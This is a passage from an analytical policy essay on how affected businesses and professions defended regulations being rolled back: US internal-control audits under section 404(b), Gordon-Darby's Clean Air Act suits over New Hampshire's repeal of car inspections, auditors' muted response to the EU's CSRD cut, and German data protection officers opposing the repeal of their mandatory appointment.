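A second explanation is that the audit firms' clients want the exemption. The company being audited pays the fee, and an auditor that loses a client loses the whole audit, not just the attestation. A firm that lobbied hard against the exemption would be defending a cost that its clients' own trade associations were trying to remove. An industry can fight its customers, as equipment makers did when they opposed the supermarkets that buy from them, but an auditor works closely with a client's finance department every year and needs its cooperation.

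The comments fit this explanation. NASAA and Better Markets, which do not depend on listed companies for fees, opposed the exemption most strongly. This is weak evidence, because organizations that exist to protect investors would probably have done so anyway.

The audit firms are also heavily regulated. PCAOB inspectors review attestation work and can criticize or penalize a firm that does it badly, so the service brings risk as well as revenue. In Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Proposal Would Preserve Quality and Ease Burdens* (2026), Allison Henry of the Pennsylvania Institute of Certified Public Accountants notes that the number of PCAOB-registered firms fell by roughly 21 per cent between 2021 and 2025. She attributes part of the decline to firms deciding that serving public companies is not worthwhile. Henry was supporting a plan to loosen the PCAOB's quality-control rules for auditors.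 It is awkward for a profession to insist that its clients need more regulation while seeking less for itself.

The SEC, which wants to cut back section 404(b), also appoints the PCAOB's members and approves its standards, so auditors have good reason to stay on friendly terms with the agency. They were similarly cautious about the plan for twice-yearly reporting, which would reduce the number of quarterly reviews they are paid to do. The Center for Audit Quality (2026) said in its July newsletter that auditors were ready to provide assurance "under whatever framework regulators establish".

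All of these reasons probably mattered, but public letters cannot show how much weight each had in private. Together they left the profession with few ways to fight the proposed rule. It wrote letters and offered compromises, and nothing in its public position suggests that it would sue. An audit firm that did so would be suing its own regulator to preserve a service that many of its clients do not want. If the SEC adopts the rule, Georgiev's argument about the agency's authority could give someone else grounds for a lawsuit.

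### Is the audit of controls worth its cost?

According to the SEC, less than 6 per cent of exempt companies voluntarily bought an attestation in 2024, which suggests that most managers think it costs more than it is worth to them. But managers may undervalue it, because part of the benefit goes to investors in general, who can trust published accounts more, and because some managers may prefer less scrutiny.

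Exempt companies report worse controls. In recent years managers found at least one material weakness at about 5 per cent of large accelerated filers, 16 per cent of accelerated filers and 42 per cent of the rest, all of which are exempt. About a quarter of this last group reported ineffective controls four years in a row, compared with 4 per cent of accelerated filers. Auditors do not explain the whole difference, because exempt companies are also smaller and younger and often lose money. The persistence of the weaknesses is stronger evidence of the auditors' effect, since it suggests that many companies leave known problems unrepaired when no auditor has to report on them. Even so, a small company may leave a weakness unrepaired because it cannot afford another accountant.

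*Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) examines small exempt companies between 2007 and 2014 and estimates how many wrongly told investors that their controls were effective. It estimates that the exemption saved about $388 million in audit fees. It also estimates that companies that failed to repair their weaknesses earned about $719 million less as a result, and that about $935 million of share-price falls came later than they would have with honest disclosure.

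These figures are serious evidence for attestation, but they are less certain than they look. They depend on identifying weaknesses that companies did not report, which nobody can observe directly. The $935 million is also a different kind of cost from the lost earnings, because when bad news arrives late, people who buy the shares in the meantime pay too much but those who sell to them gain. The $719 million matters more because the companies could have earned it, and it alone is nearly twice the saving in fees.

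Other research also supports the auditors. SEC staff concluded in 2011 that auditors' testing had generally revealed weaknesses that managers had not disclosed. Even insiders at the companies that paid for the audits said in a survey from 2008 and 2009 that the benefits of section 404(b) outweighed its costs, especially once they had some experience of it.

The best evidence for the exemption comes from the 2020 change. The SEC cites a study that compared newly exempt companies with similar ones that still needed an attestation. Many of the exempt companies stopped buying attestations, but the study found no significant difference in the weaknesses that managers disclosed or in the quality of financial reports. Mondaq reports that some commenters submitted research linking earlier exemptions for low-revenue companies to more share issuance and investment, again without a detectable decline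 in reporting quality. The researchers warned against extending their findings too far. A company with little revenue has fewer sales to misstate, so the findings may not apply to a manufacturer with factories in ten countries.

Evidence on corrected accounts does not clearly favour either side. Small exempt companies have had to issue major corrections only slightly more often than accelerated filers. Newly listed companies that qualify for the 2012 exemption have done so more often, but they are also younger, and young companies make more mistakes.

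The SEC estimates that its whole proposal, including lighter disclosure rules unrelated to auditors, would save companies about $1.87 billion a year. It puts the monetized costs at only $73,960 a year because it counted only changes in compliance costs. The agency discusses the possible harm from less reliable accounts at length but gives it no dollar value, so these estimates are not enough to determine whether investors would gain.

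The SEC also hopes that lower costs will persuade more companies to list their shares. The number of companies filing its domestic forms fell from 6,996 in 2004 to 5,976 in 2024. The SEC cites research that attributes part of the decline to regulation, and other studies that attribute it to mergers and the growth of private investment. SEC chairman Paul Atkins often compares today's roughly 4,700 exchange-listed companies with about 7,800 in 1997. Much of that fall happened before the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, so section 404(b) can explain at most part of it.

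Of the 1,596 companies that would gain the exemption, 964 are already large accelerated filers. Analysts and big shareholders usually watch these companies, and few report weak controls, so auditors attesting to their controls may find fewer problems than at a small company. But these companies can most easily afford an attestation, which weakens the argument about disproportionate cost that justified earlier exemptions. The research gives little guidance on how their controls would change, because much of it dates from the first years of section 404 and the studies of later exemptions covered smaller companies.

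## The contractor that sued to keep New Hampshire's car inspections

Audit firms had plenty of work besides section 404(b), but the New Hampshire subsidiary of Gordon-Darby, which runs vehicle testing programmes, worked only on the state's yearly car inspections. When the state abolished the inspections in 2025, Gordon-Darby sued. In January 2026 a federal judge ordered the state to keep the programme going, but it stopped within days anyway.

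### One vendor and many garages

Car owners had to visit a certified garage every year in their birth month. A mechanic checked that the car was safe to drive, then read its onboard computer, which monitors the parts that control emissions. Drivers who skipped the inspection risked a fine or the loss of their registration.

Gordon-Darby had been the only vendor since 2004. It supplied the garages with testing equipment and stickers, and ran the database of results. It charged the garages a fee for each test and the state nothing, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Gordon-Darby Holdings, Inc. v. NH Department of Safety, Commissioner et al* (2026). The company had won the contract three times in competitive bidding. The latest contract ran until the end of 2026, but the state could cancel it on thirty days' notice.

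The subsidiary expected the repeal to cost it about $4.1 million in revenue over the last eleven months of the contract. It would also have to lay off its staff, collect its equipment from the garages and write off supplies it could not use elsewhere. The parent company had several other clients, so only the subsidiary was likely to go out of business. The subsidiary's income began to fall before the repeal took effect, because many drivers stopped getting their cars inspected. Garages did a third fewer inspections in November 2025 than a year earlier, and the decline since July had cost the subsidiary about $350,000.

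### A state rule with federal force

The Clean Air Act requires every state to write a plan for meeting federal air-quality standards. Once EPA approves the plan, federal courts can enforce it, and the state must follow it until EPA approves a change. New Hampshire's plan had to include emissions inspections because parts of the state had failed the ozone standard. The state also belongs to the Ozone Transport Region, a group Congress created in 1990 for north-eastern states because ozone drifts across state borders. EPA added the inspections to the plan in 2001, according to the New Hampshire Bulletin's *NH Republicans celebrate end of vehicle inspections as EPA head visits*.

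The legislature could therefore repeal the state's inspection law, but the federal duty would remain until EPA lifted it. EPA can lift the duty if a state shows that it no longer needs the measure. In 2022, EPA let parts of Maine leave the region.

However, the federal duty covered only part of the inspection. When New Hampshire updated its plan in 2022, it submitted the rules on emissions checks but not those on safety checks. Drivers got both checks in one visit, but only state law required the safety check.

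### Repeal through the budget

Republican lawmakers put the repeal into the state's two-year budget, which Governor Kelly Ayotte signed on 27 June 2025. NHPR's *EPA takes initial steps to approve end of NH vehicle inspection program* (2026) reports that mechanics and car dealers opposed the repeal. Jason Osborne, the House majority leader, later said that a separate bill would have faced pressure from industry groups, so "we kind of had to bury it into the budget process". If he was right, the mechanics and dealers were strong enough to defeat a separate bill. But they could not persuade lawmakers to give up a whole budget to stop the repeal.

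Robert Scott, who runs the state's environment department, warned lawmakers that they were risking lawsuits and federal enforcement. The law nevertheless ended inspections on 31 January 2026, whether or not EPA had agreed. The state did not send EPA its formal request until 24 December, and EPA normally takes 18 months to review such requests.

### An injunction that restarted nothing

The Clean Air Act allows any person who gives sixty days' notice to sue someone who is violating an emission standard. Environmental groups often bring these "citizen suits", but companies can too. Gordon-Darby gave notice in October 2025 and on 8 December sued the two commissioners responsible for the programme. On 27 January Judge Landya McCafferty ordered the commissioners not to end the programme and to take all steps necessary to continue it.

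They needed a vendor to continue the programme, but the state had already cancelled Gordon-Darby's contract. The governor and the Executive Council, an elected body of five, had to approve any extension. On 4 February both commissioners and the state's attorney general asked for sixty more days, and the Council refused by three votes to two. The state then suspended the programme and told garages to return their unused stickers. In March it invited bids for a new contract that covered only emissions checks.

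Gordon-Darby asked McCafferty, of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, to take the first step towards holding the commissioners in contempt. She refused on 29 April, finding that they had made diligent efforts to comply and were not to blame for the Council's vote. Her injunction bound two officials who were willing to obey it, but the power to extend the contract lay with people Gordon-Darby had not sued. The state could be fined for every day of non-compliance, according to New England Public Media's *Feds say they will fast-track decision on NH car inspection repeal* (2026), but nobody had ordered it to pay.

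### Suing before the violation

The commissioners argued that Gordon-Darby had no right to sue because the state could cancel the company's contract at will. McCafferty disagreed. Anyone who sues in federal court must have suffered an injury or be about to suffer one, and lost income counts as an injury. The company's commercial interest in the rule therefore allowed it to sue.

The weakness of Gordon-Darby's contract even helped its case for an injunction. Judges usually grant one only if a later payment could not make up for the harm. The Clean Air Act does not provide damages for people who bring citizen suits, and the contract capped the state's liability at the total contract price, which was zero because the state paid the company nothing.

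Timing was a bigger problem, because the Act allows suits against anyone "in violation of" a standard, and inspections were still compulsory when Gordon-Darby sued. McCafferty read the phrase as describing a condition that a person can be in without breaking the law on that particular day. She relied on *Gwaltney*, a 1987 Supreme Court case about similar wording in the Clean Water Act. The Court ruled out suits over violations wholly in the past, but allowed them where the plaintiff alleged in good faith that violations were continuing or recurring. Both sides agreed that New Hampshire would break the law on 31 January unless EPA acted first, and any trial would come after that. McCafferty also thought the state was already breaching its plan by telling drivers that inspections would end and by cancelling the vendor's contract.

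On 30 April the federal appeals court in Boston suspended McCafferty's injunction, for reasons summarized in the Climate Litigation Database's *Gordon-Darby Holdings, Inc. v. NH Department of Safety, Commissioner*. The judges thought she had probably been wrong to accept a complaint about a violation that had not yet begun when the company filed it. In many of the cases she cited, the defendant had already broken the law and the question was whether it would do so again. The judges also doubted that the duties the state had allegedly already breached were emission standards. They thought Gordon-Darby stood to lose only a chance to bid for a new contract, while the state would be harmed by having to run a programme that its legislature had repealed.

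This was a preliminary ruling on who would probably win. By then the violation that Gordon-Darby had predicted was three months old, so the main objection was that it had filed its complaint too early. The appeals court's reading of "in violation of" is reasonable, but it makes citizen suits much less useful to a business that depends on a rule. If Gordon-Darby had waited until the inspections stopped and then given sixty days' notice, it could not have sued before April, after two months without revenue.

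*First Circuit Stays Court Order Commandeering New Hampshire*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, calls the lawsuit "a transparent ploy to preserve a lucrative contract". The company's motive was obvious, but it has no bearing on whether the state was breaking federal law. The post's more serious objection is that the injunction violated the Constitution's anti-commandeering doctrine, which bars the federal government from forcing states to carry out federal programmes. The appeals court did not rule on this. If the objection is correct, the lawsuit would have failed even if it had been filed at the right time.

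### A resident's lawsuit and EPA's proposal

Gordon-Darby withdrew its case on 7 May, saying that nobody could now dispute the violation and that it planned to give notice of a new suit. Instead, the next suit came from Marilyn Jonas, a resident with asthma. Bookman (2026), in *New Hampshire woman sues state over end of vehicle inspections*, reported in July that Gordon-Darby had joined her suit, while the New Hampshire Bulletin says the company's attorneys are supporting it. In either case, the company is closely connected to the suit, and its spokesperson has answered questions on Jonas's behalf.

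Jonas sued after the inspections had stopped, so her case does not have the same timing problem. She is also a more sympathetic plaintiff than a contractor. But she has to show that the end of inspections harmed her, and her claim that the air has gotten worse since February will be harder to prove than a loss of fees.

Meanwhile EPA was helping the state. Its regional administrator, Mark Sanborn, had warned that ending inspections without approval would violate federal law, but the agency took no action when New Hampshire ended them anyway. In March EPA promised a decision by the end of 2026, about six months earlier than usual. In August it proposed to let the state leave the Ozone Transport Region and drop the inspections from its plan. *Vehicle Liberty Win*, an article in the conservative Western Journal, reports that the approval would lapse unless, within a year, the state submitted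 a further plan that kept inspections as a backup measure.

The public could comment until 25 September. Five days later EPA's head, Lee Zeldin, visited New Hampshire to celebrate with Republican lawmakers. He said he still had 400 pages of comments to review. An EPA official said the agency aimed to publish its final decision by the end of the year.

New Hampshire has a reasonable case for leaving. From 2022 to 2024, all twelve of its monitoring sites recorded ozone at or below 65 parts per billion, under the federal limit of 70. The state also projected that emissions of nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone, would fall by 16 per cent between 2022 and 2026 even without inspections, partly because newer cars are cleaner. This projection is evidence that the state can meet the standard, but it does not show how much cleaner the air would be with inspections. Gordon-Darby's spokesperson argued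 that regional averages are a poor guide to the air one person breathes on a particular street.

### Do inspections make roads safer?

Some mechanics warned that ending inspections would put more unsafe vehicles on the road. Supporters of the repeal replied that cars had become safer and that the change would increase personal freedom. Police can still fine drivers for bald tyres or cracked windscreens. McCafferty accepted that inspections keep unsafe cars off the roads, but she did not examine how many crashes they prevent.

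The best evidence doesn't show that inspections reduce accidents, which weakens the mechanics' case. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Effects of Periodic Motor Vehicle Inspection on Accident Rates* (Fosser, 1992) describes an experiment that randomly assigned about 204,000 Norwegian cars to yearly inspections for three years, a single inspection or none. The inspections improved the cars' condition, but the three groups had similar accident rates. In *It's No Accident*, Hoagland and Woolley (2018) compared New Jersey, which stopped checking the mechanical safety of passenger cars in 2010, with a weighted combination of other states. They found no significant increase in accidents caused by car failure.

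A small benefit could still exist without showing up in such studies. The GAO reported in 2015 that failed components play a part in about 2 to 7 per cent of crashes. If inspections prevented a quarter of these, crashes would fall by less than 2 per cent, which would be hard to detect in a state as small as New Hampshire. The Norwegian cars also had much older designs than those on the road today. Even so, this evidence gives little reason to think that yearly safety checks save many lives, and the mechanics who defended them earned money from both the inspections and the repairs.

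### Why the defence failed

Drivers saw the cost of this rule much more clearly than they see the cost of the ethanol mandate. They had to make an appointment, pay the garage and sometimes pay for repairs before they could get a sticker. Osborne said constituents complained of repairs that might not have been necessary, and joked about a $5,000 birthday bill "for a light on a dashboard", surely an extreme case. A political party took up the drivers' complaint, as in the countermobilization that Patashnik describes, although Olson would expect such a scattered group to stay quiet.

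The garages and dealers had members and customers across the state, but both federal lawsuits depended on Gordon-Darby or its lawyers. Many garages could keep repairing cars without the inspection programme, and some still offer voluntary inspections. Gordon-Darby had more reason to fight, and it did not have to persuade other companies to share the legal bill. But a single vendor brings few votes, and opponents can easily describe the rule as a favour to it. Gordon-Darby's stake was also small and short-lived, since its contract would have expired in December 2026 and it might have lost the next tender.

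Gordon-Darby had a strong legal argument, but EPA could remove its basis by changing the state's plan. Ethanol producers also faced hostile EPA officials, but they had senators who could pressure the White House. In New Hampshire, the state's Republican leaders and the Trump administration both wanted inspections to end, so a lawsuit could do little more than delay the repeal until EPA approved it.

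The suspension has probably made it harder to bring inspections back. McCafferty doubted that other companies would invest in equipment for a programme the state was trying to abolish. If ozone levels rose and New Hampshire needed its backup measure, it would have to find a vendor willing to take that risk after seeing what happened to Gordon-Darby.

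## Auditors and the EU's cut to sustainability reporting

European auditors lost most of a new market before it had fully opened, whereas Gordon-Darby lost a business it had run in New Hampshire for two decades. In 2022 the European Union passed a law that would make tens of thousands of companies report on their environmental and social effects and pay an outside firm to check the report. In February 2025 the Commission proposed cutting back the law, which required the first companies to report that year. The accountancy profession stood to earn a good deal from the checks, but it accepted much of the cut.

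### What the 2022 law required

The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) required companies to describe how they affect people and the environment, and how environmental and social problems could affect their finances. A food manufacturer might report how much water its factories take from a dry region, and the risk that drought will raise the price of its ingredients. The EU's reporting standards contain around 1,100 items of information, according to the data and advisory firm ISS-Corporate, though a company could leave out topics that were not significant for it.

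A 2014 law already covered listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees. Auditors had to confirm that these companies had published a report, but not that it was accurate. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2022/2464* (2022), the text of the CSRD, cites significant evidence that many companies left out important facts such as their greenhouse gas emissions, and describes the published information as hard to compare and not very reliable. Investors and campaign groups, the main intended readers, cannot inspect a company's records, so the legislators added an outside check on the reports.

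The CSRD extended the duty to all large companies, listed or not, and to smaller listed ones. The first group, mostly companies that the 2014 law already covered, had to report in 2025 on the previous year. Other large companies were due to follow in 2026, smaller listed companies in 2027 and some non-European companies in 2029.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

"Assurance" is the accounting term for an outside check that ends in a signed conclusion. In limited assurance, the auditor does relatively few tests and concludes that it found nothing to suggest the report is materially wrong. In reasonable assurance, the auditor does far more work and states that the report meets the standard. Audits of financial accounts provide reasonable assurance.

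Suppose a company reports that its factories emitted 80,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. For limited assurance, the auditor might ask staff how they calculated the figure, compare it with last year's and look into unusual changes. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would also test the company's controls over the data and trace a sample of the numbers back to fuel bills and meter readings.

Both kinds of assurance cover whether a company prepared its statements according to the standards, not whether it treats the environment well. If a company says it will halve its emissions by 2035, even reasonable assurance doesn't cover whether the plan will work.

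The CSRD first required limited assurance. The Commission, which drafts EU laws, was then to study whether reasonable assurance was feasible and, if so, adopt a standard for it by October 2028. The legislators wanted to phase in the cost and give the market for these checks time to develop. They also worried that the big audit firms would become even more dominant, so they let each country open the work to other accredited providers, such as certification companies.

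### From proposal to law in thirteen months

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, published a report on Europe's competitiveness that drew attention to the cost of complying with the CSRD. Two months later, EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution". On 26 February 2025 the Commission responded with a package of changes called the Omnibus.

One part postponed reporting by two years for companies that had not yet started. Parliament and the national governments quickly passed this "stop-the-clock" law, which took effect in April. The other part proposed changes to the CSRD itself. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would exempt companies with up to 1,000 employees, about 80 per cent of those covered. It would also drop the planned move to reasonable assurance, so that companies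 could be sure their assurance costs would not rise later.

The Commission, Parliament and governments all had to agree on the law, and all three wanted to remove reasonable assurance, according to the Dutch law firm De Brauw (2025). In November, Parliament voted 382 to 249 for a negotiating position that narrowed the law's scope further than the Commission had proposed, to companies with an average of 1,750 employees, as Touadi reports in *The European Parliament’s position on the Omnibus I proposal*. The negotiators reached a deal on 9 December. Parliament approved it a week later by 428 votes to 218, according to Agence Europe's *Final green light from European Parliament for first ‘omnibus’ simplification package* (2025). The new law took effect on 18 March 2026.

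| | 2022 directive | 2025 proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main size test | Two of three: over 250 employees, €50m turnover, €25m balance sheet | Over 1,000 employees, and over €50m turnover or €25m balance sheet | Over 1,000 employees and over €450m turnover |
| Smaller listed companies | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| Companies covered | More than 49,000 | Fewer than 10,000 | About 6,000 |
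| Assurance | Limited, later reasonable if feasible | Limited | Limited |
| Deadline for an EU limited assurance standard | October 2026 | None | July 2027 |

The first two totals come from a guide by the accounting firm Grant Thornton, *What are the most important changes in the omnibus proposal*. The third comes from the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which estimates how many EU companies met the same two thresholds under a related law on supply chains. Together, the totals imply that the final law exempts nearly 90 per cent of the companies the CSRD was meant to cover.

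### What auditors stood to earn

Under the original plan, auditors and their competitors would have sold more than 49,000 checks a year. At an illustrative average fee of €50,000 for limited assurance, the market would have been worth about €2.5 billion a year, or twice that if reasonable assurance had doubled the fee. With 6,000 clients and no move to reasonable assurance, it would be worth €300 million a year. The actual percentage loss is probably smaller, because the remaining companies are the largest and would pay the highest fees.

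ISS-Corporate cites an estimate that compliance would cost a large company in the first group €680,000. The estimate includes gathering the information as well as assurance, so auditors would have received only part of the money.

Audit firms seem to have spent little that they could not recover. Erhvervsstyrelsen's (the Danish Business Authority's) *AMVAB* (2024) drew on interviews with six audit firms. It estimated that the CSRD's new rules for auditors would cost Danish firms just under 1.3 million kroner (about €170,000) initially and about 8.8 million kroner (€1.2 million) a year after that. These administrative costs probably leave out most of what firms spent on recruiting specialists to win the work. But an auditor who has learned to check emissions data can also work for companies that buy assurance voluntarily, or return to financial audits.

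### The accountants' response

The day after the Commission published its proposals, Accountancy Europe (2025), which represents national accountancy bodies, said it would "fully support efforts to cut administrative and reporting burdens". It regretted that the two-year delay would leave investors with less information, but added that assurance providers could use the time to learn from the first reports. It defended outside checks as a way to make reports more credible. It also wrote that "we recognise the need to re-evaluate the potential transition" to a higher level of assurance, which would have brought its members more work.

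Accountancy Europe had already sent the Commission suggestions for reducing burdens, according to BDO's *Accountancy Europe recommends reducing administrative burdens*. ICAEW (2025), a British accountancy body, said the changes significantly scaled back the EU's ambition, but it was pleased that the Commission would reconsider which companies had to report.

This was close to what business wanted on simplification. In 2023 the Commission asked for views on reducing reporting requirements and received 193 responses, including 84 from business associations, 35 from companies and only 18 from non-governmental organizations. Respondents mainly asked for simpler rules on sustainability. Some business groups argued that even limited assurance was a serious challenge for companies and auditors, and that 2028 was too early for anything more demanding. The accountants disagreed with business mainly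 over how many companies should report, and they expressed this mildly.

They pushed harder on the rules for their own work. The Commission had proposed to drop the deadline for a limited assurance standard and issue guidelines instead. Accountancy Europe's *Letter to CEAOB on sustainability assurance guidelines and standards* (2025), addressed to Europe's audit regulators, asked for public consultation on the guidelines and recommended basing an EU standard on the international standard ISSA 5000. Accountancy Europe's *Views on sustainability assurance* (2025), published the same month, asked for all assurance providers to meet equivalent requirements on qualifications, independence and oversight, but did not argue for reasonable assurance.

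Holding certification companies to requirements equivalent to those for accountants would help protect readers from careless checks. It could also raise those companies' costs of competing with accountants, who already meet most of the requirements. Stigler argued that industries seek this kind of advantage from regulation.

The final law set a new deadline for the standard. After negotiators had agreed on the text, Accountancy Europe's *Political compromise on sustainability omnibus proposal* (2025) welcomed the deadline but said "we regret to see the CSRD scope significantly reduced". It complained that the law would cover even fewer companies than the 2014 law.

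### Investors, campaigners and reporting companies

Investors and campaigners defended the CSRD more forcefully. Three weeks before the Commission published its proposals, three investor groups issued a joint statement supporting the existing rules, reproduced in Vote Earth Now's *Statement from 200 Investors Managing €6 Trillion Urging the EU* (2025). Even these investors wanted simpler technical standards and lower reporting costs. After the proposals came out, the European Coalition for Corporate Justice, a network of campaign groups, denounced them in *EU Commission’s Omnibus proposal is full-scale deregulation designed to dismantle corporate accountability* (2025).

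The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, examined how the Commission had prepared the proposals. The Commission argued that it had needed to act urgently. The Ombudsman can criticize an institution but cannot block a law, so the inquiry gave opponents of the cut much less power than people have when they challenge an agency's rule in an American court.

Data and consulting firms had mixed interests. Legislators had expected the CSRD to help data providers, who sell information from company reports to investors. With fewer reports, these firms have less to collect, but investors may pay them for estimates to fill the gaps. Consultants lose clients who no longer have to report, but they and law firms can advise companies on the new rules. *Final adoption of Omnibus I Directive simplifying CSRD and CSDDD*, from the law firm CMS, suggests that companies check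 whether they still need the preparations they have begun.

Companies that had already reported had less reason than refrigerant manufacturers to want their competitors to bear the same costs, because a competitor that stops reporting on sustainability saves some money but still sells the same product. They would also have to keep paying for a report every year, and the Omnibus exempted many of them. Those in the first group with no more than 1,000 employees will not have to report from 2027, and governments may exempt them for 2025 and 2026 as well.

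### Why the auditors did not defend more of it

The timing hurt the CSRD's defenders because the Commission published its proposals before most of the companies that were supposed to buy assurance had ever done so. The stop-the-clock law then removed the next group of clients before they had to publish a report. Audit firms therefore had little of the sunk investment that Coate and Morris's model relies on. If the proposals had come in 2030, a larger and more experienced sustainability audit business might have resisted harder.

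The accountants may have asked for so little because the companies that would pay for the checks wanted fewer of them, as companies did with the American audits of internal controls. Investors and campaigners, who do not earn fees from these companies, spoke more freely. Timing is a weaker explanation, because the accountants' trade bodies already existed, had months to campaign and knew what reasonable assurance would have been worth to their members.

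The accountants' commercial interest also made them easy to criticize. The Commission wrote that it wanted to reduce the risk that assurance providers "inadvertently encourage" companies to report unnecessary information. This concern is plausible because auditors can be blamed for an omission but seldom for letting a company report too much. If the profession had campaigned loudly for more assurance, the criticism would have been more convincing.

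Unfinished national laws were a further problem. An EU directive generally binds companies only once their country has put it into national law. The deadline for doing this with the CSRD was July 2024, according to Compliance & Risks' *EU Omnibus I Finalized*. Germany, the EU's largest economy, missed it, and Luxembourg's version was still a bill in 2026, according to CMS. Auditors in these countries did not have even the first group of companies as compulsory clients. This probably mattered less than the other causes, because France had passed its law in 2023 and its government still pressed for lighter EU rules.

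### Whether the cut was a good idea

EFRAG's *Cost benefit Analysis on Draft Amended ESRS* (2025), a study for the body that drafts the EU's reporting standards, counts lower assurance costs as a saving for companies. It then considers what investors and the public lose when companies publish less. This is the right comparison, though the value of information that somebody might have used is much harder to estimate than the price of an audit.

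Simplifying the standards seems sensible. EFRAG aimed to remove more than half of the compulsory items, and Accountancy Europe had itself complained of too much detail. The case for exempting nine companies in ten is weaker. An unlisted chemical company with 900 employees can do a lot of damage to a river, and the people living beside it may now have no published report to consult. But many smaller companies had never reported before and had no staff to do it. The Commission expected most of the package's savings to come from exempting companies, and much less from simplifying their reports.

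### The audit duty that survived

Every company that still has to report must also buy limited assurance. The Commission never proposed to abolish this requirement, so its survival was not a great victory for the auditors. The remaining companies can also afford assurance more easily. For a company at the new €450 million threshold, even the full €680,000 compliance cost would be about 0.15 per cent of turnover. These companies already have an auditor, and their large shareholders often want someone to check the figures.

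Most companies that objected to the CSRD had little reason to attack its audit requirement separately, because an exemption from reporting would also free them from the audit. This helped keep the requirement in place, but legislators exempted most of the companies that would have paid for audits, with little resistance from the auditing profession.

The CSRD could still be extended to more companies. Accountancy Europe's *Omnibus explained* (2026) notes that the Commission must consider by April 2031 whether more companies should report. By then auditors should have an EU standard and several years of experience, so they would be better prepared to argue for an extension than they were to oppose the cut in 2025, though they would still have to do so in front of clients who do not want to pay for it.

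## Data protection officers and privacy groups under EU law

Audit firms did little to defend the CSRD, partly because the companies that would have paid them wanted it cut. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has defenders who depend less on such clients. Many organizations must appoint a data protection officer, who is often an employee with legal protection against dismissal. Non-profit privacy groups may bring complaints on behalf of individuals and get their money largely from supporters. Both are now fighting changes to the rules they depend on, the officers in Berlin and the privacy groups mainly in Brussels.

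### An officer inside the company

Article 37 of the GDPR requires public authorities to appoint a data protection officer. Organizations must also appoint one if their core activities involve monitoring people on a large scale, such as tracking phone users for advertisers, or using sensitive data on a large scale, as hospitals do. The officer may be an outside contractor, so part of the profession sells a service.

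Under Articles 38 and 39, the officer advises the organization, monitors whether it follows the law and deals with the data protection authority. If a supermarket wants to track customers around its shops with cameras, the officer advises on the risks and safeguards. The organization may not tell the officer how to do this work, or dismiss or penalize them for doing it. But managers remain responsible for compliance and can ignore the advice.

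The International Association of Privacy Professionals estimated in 2019 that about 500,000 organizations in Europe had registered a data protection officer. There are fewer officers, because one contractor can serve many clients. The German officers' association BvD has over 2,000 members, according to its *Berufsverband zum Regierungspapier* (2026). They are probably a small part of the profession in Germany. BvD also helped found a European federation of such associations.

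### Complaints on someone else's behalf

Article 80 of the GDPR lets a person authorize a non-profit body to complain to a data protection authority or go to court for them. The body must have public-interest aims and work in data protection. Countries may also let such bodies act without anyone's authorization.

The best-known privacy group in the EU is noyb, short for "none of your business", which the Austrian lawyer and activist Max Schrems helped found in Vienna in 2017. It began with a crowdfunding campaign, and its money now comes mainly from the fees of several thousand supporting members, along with donations and grants. It gets no share of the fines that authorities impose.

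Complaining to a data protection authority is free, so a small group can challenge a large company, but the group then depends on the authority to act. On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply, the privacy group noyb accused Google and three Facebook-owned services of forcing users to consent. The French authority fined Google €50 million in January 2019, after complaints from noyb and a French group. In 2021 noyb sent draft complaints about cookie banners to more than 500 companies, gave them a month to fix the banners, and then filed 422 formal complaints.

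### Germany's stricter duty

The GDPR allows countries to require data protection officers in more cases, and Germany, which created the role in the 1970s, does so. Section 38 of its data protection act requires an officer at companies where at least 20 people constantly work with automated processing of personal data. Companies that trade in personal data, do market research or carry out processing that needs a formal risk assessment must appoint an officer whatever their size.

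In June 2019, the Bundestag, the German parliament, voted to double the threshold for requiring a data protection officer from 10 people to 20. The vote took place at about 1:30 a.m., according to Haufe's *Die Datenschutzgrundverordnung wird nachjustiert und entschärft*. Christian Democrats had pushed for the change, and supporters expected that nine in ten craft businesses would no longer need an officer. Ulrich Kelber, then the federal data protection commissioner, warned that companies would lose expertise and later have to pay outsiders for it.

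A committee of the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, later proposed to abolish the duty. BvD objected in March 2024, according to its *Aufsichtsbehörden und steigende Beschwerden* (2026). The government's bill that year left the duty almost unchanged, according to Haufe's *Gesetzentwurf zur Änderung des Bundesdatenschutzgesetz*. It is unclear whether the officers' objections made any difference.

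On 4 December 2025 the chancellor and the state premiers agreed to drop the national duty and rely on Article 37 alone. The coalition parties sounded more cautious in July 2026. Haufe's *Datenschutzreform der Koalition* reports that they wanted to "reduce" the number of officers in small and medium-sized companies, with exceptions for health data, biometric data and systematic profiling.

### A repeal inside another bill

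The interior ministry returned to full repeal in a draft dated 27 November 2026, which would end the national duty on 1 January 2028. The change is part of a bill on administrative procedure that is mostly about faster permits, and the ministry's announcement of the bill doesn't mention it. de lege data's *Bürokratieabbau per Hintertür* (2026), a post on a German privacy law blog, suggests that the ministry may have wanted to hide the change. New Hampshire's lawmakers similarly put the end of car inspections into a budget.

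Presse Augsburg reported in *BMI plant Genehmigungsfiktion nach drei Monaten* that the cabinet would vote on the bill on 2 December. On 3 December, de lege data still described the repeal as a ministry draft. The Bundestag would also have to pass it.

A German furniture maker with 60 office staff who work with customer data must have a data protection officer today. From 2028 it would probably not need one, because its core business is making furniture. It would still have to keep records of its data processing, report breaches and tell customers who ask what data it holds on them. If its officer is an employee, he or she would lose the special protection against dismissal that German law gives to mandatory officers. The draft keeps this protection only where EU law requires an officer, and has no transition period.

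BvD has been much blunter than the accountants were about the CSRD. Five days after the 2025 decision, BvD's *Die Rolle der Datenschutzbeauftragten (DSB) stärken* (2025) called equating fewer officers with fewer duties a deception and argued that managers would have to do the work themselves or pay lawyers. BvD is also open about its interest. Its entry in the German lobby register, Lobbyregister's *Novellierung BDSG mit Blick auf Datenschutzbeauftragte* (2026), gives its aim as protecting officers' interests, especially their appointment and position.

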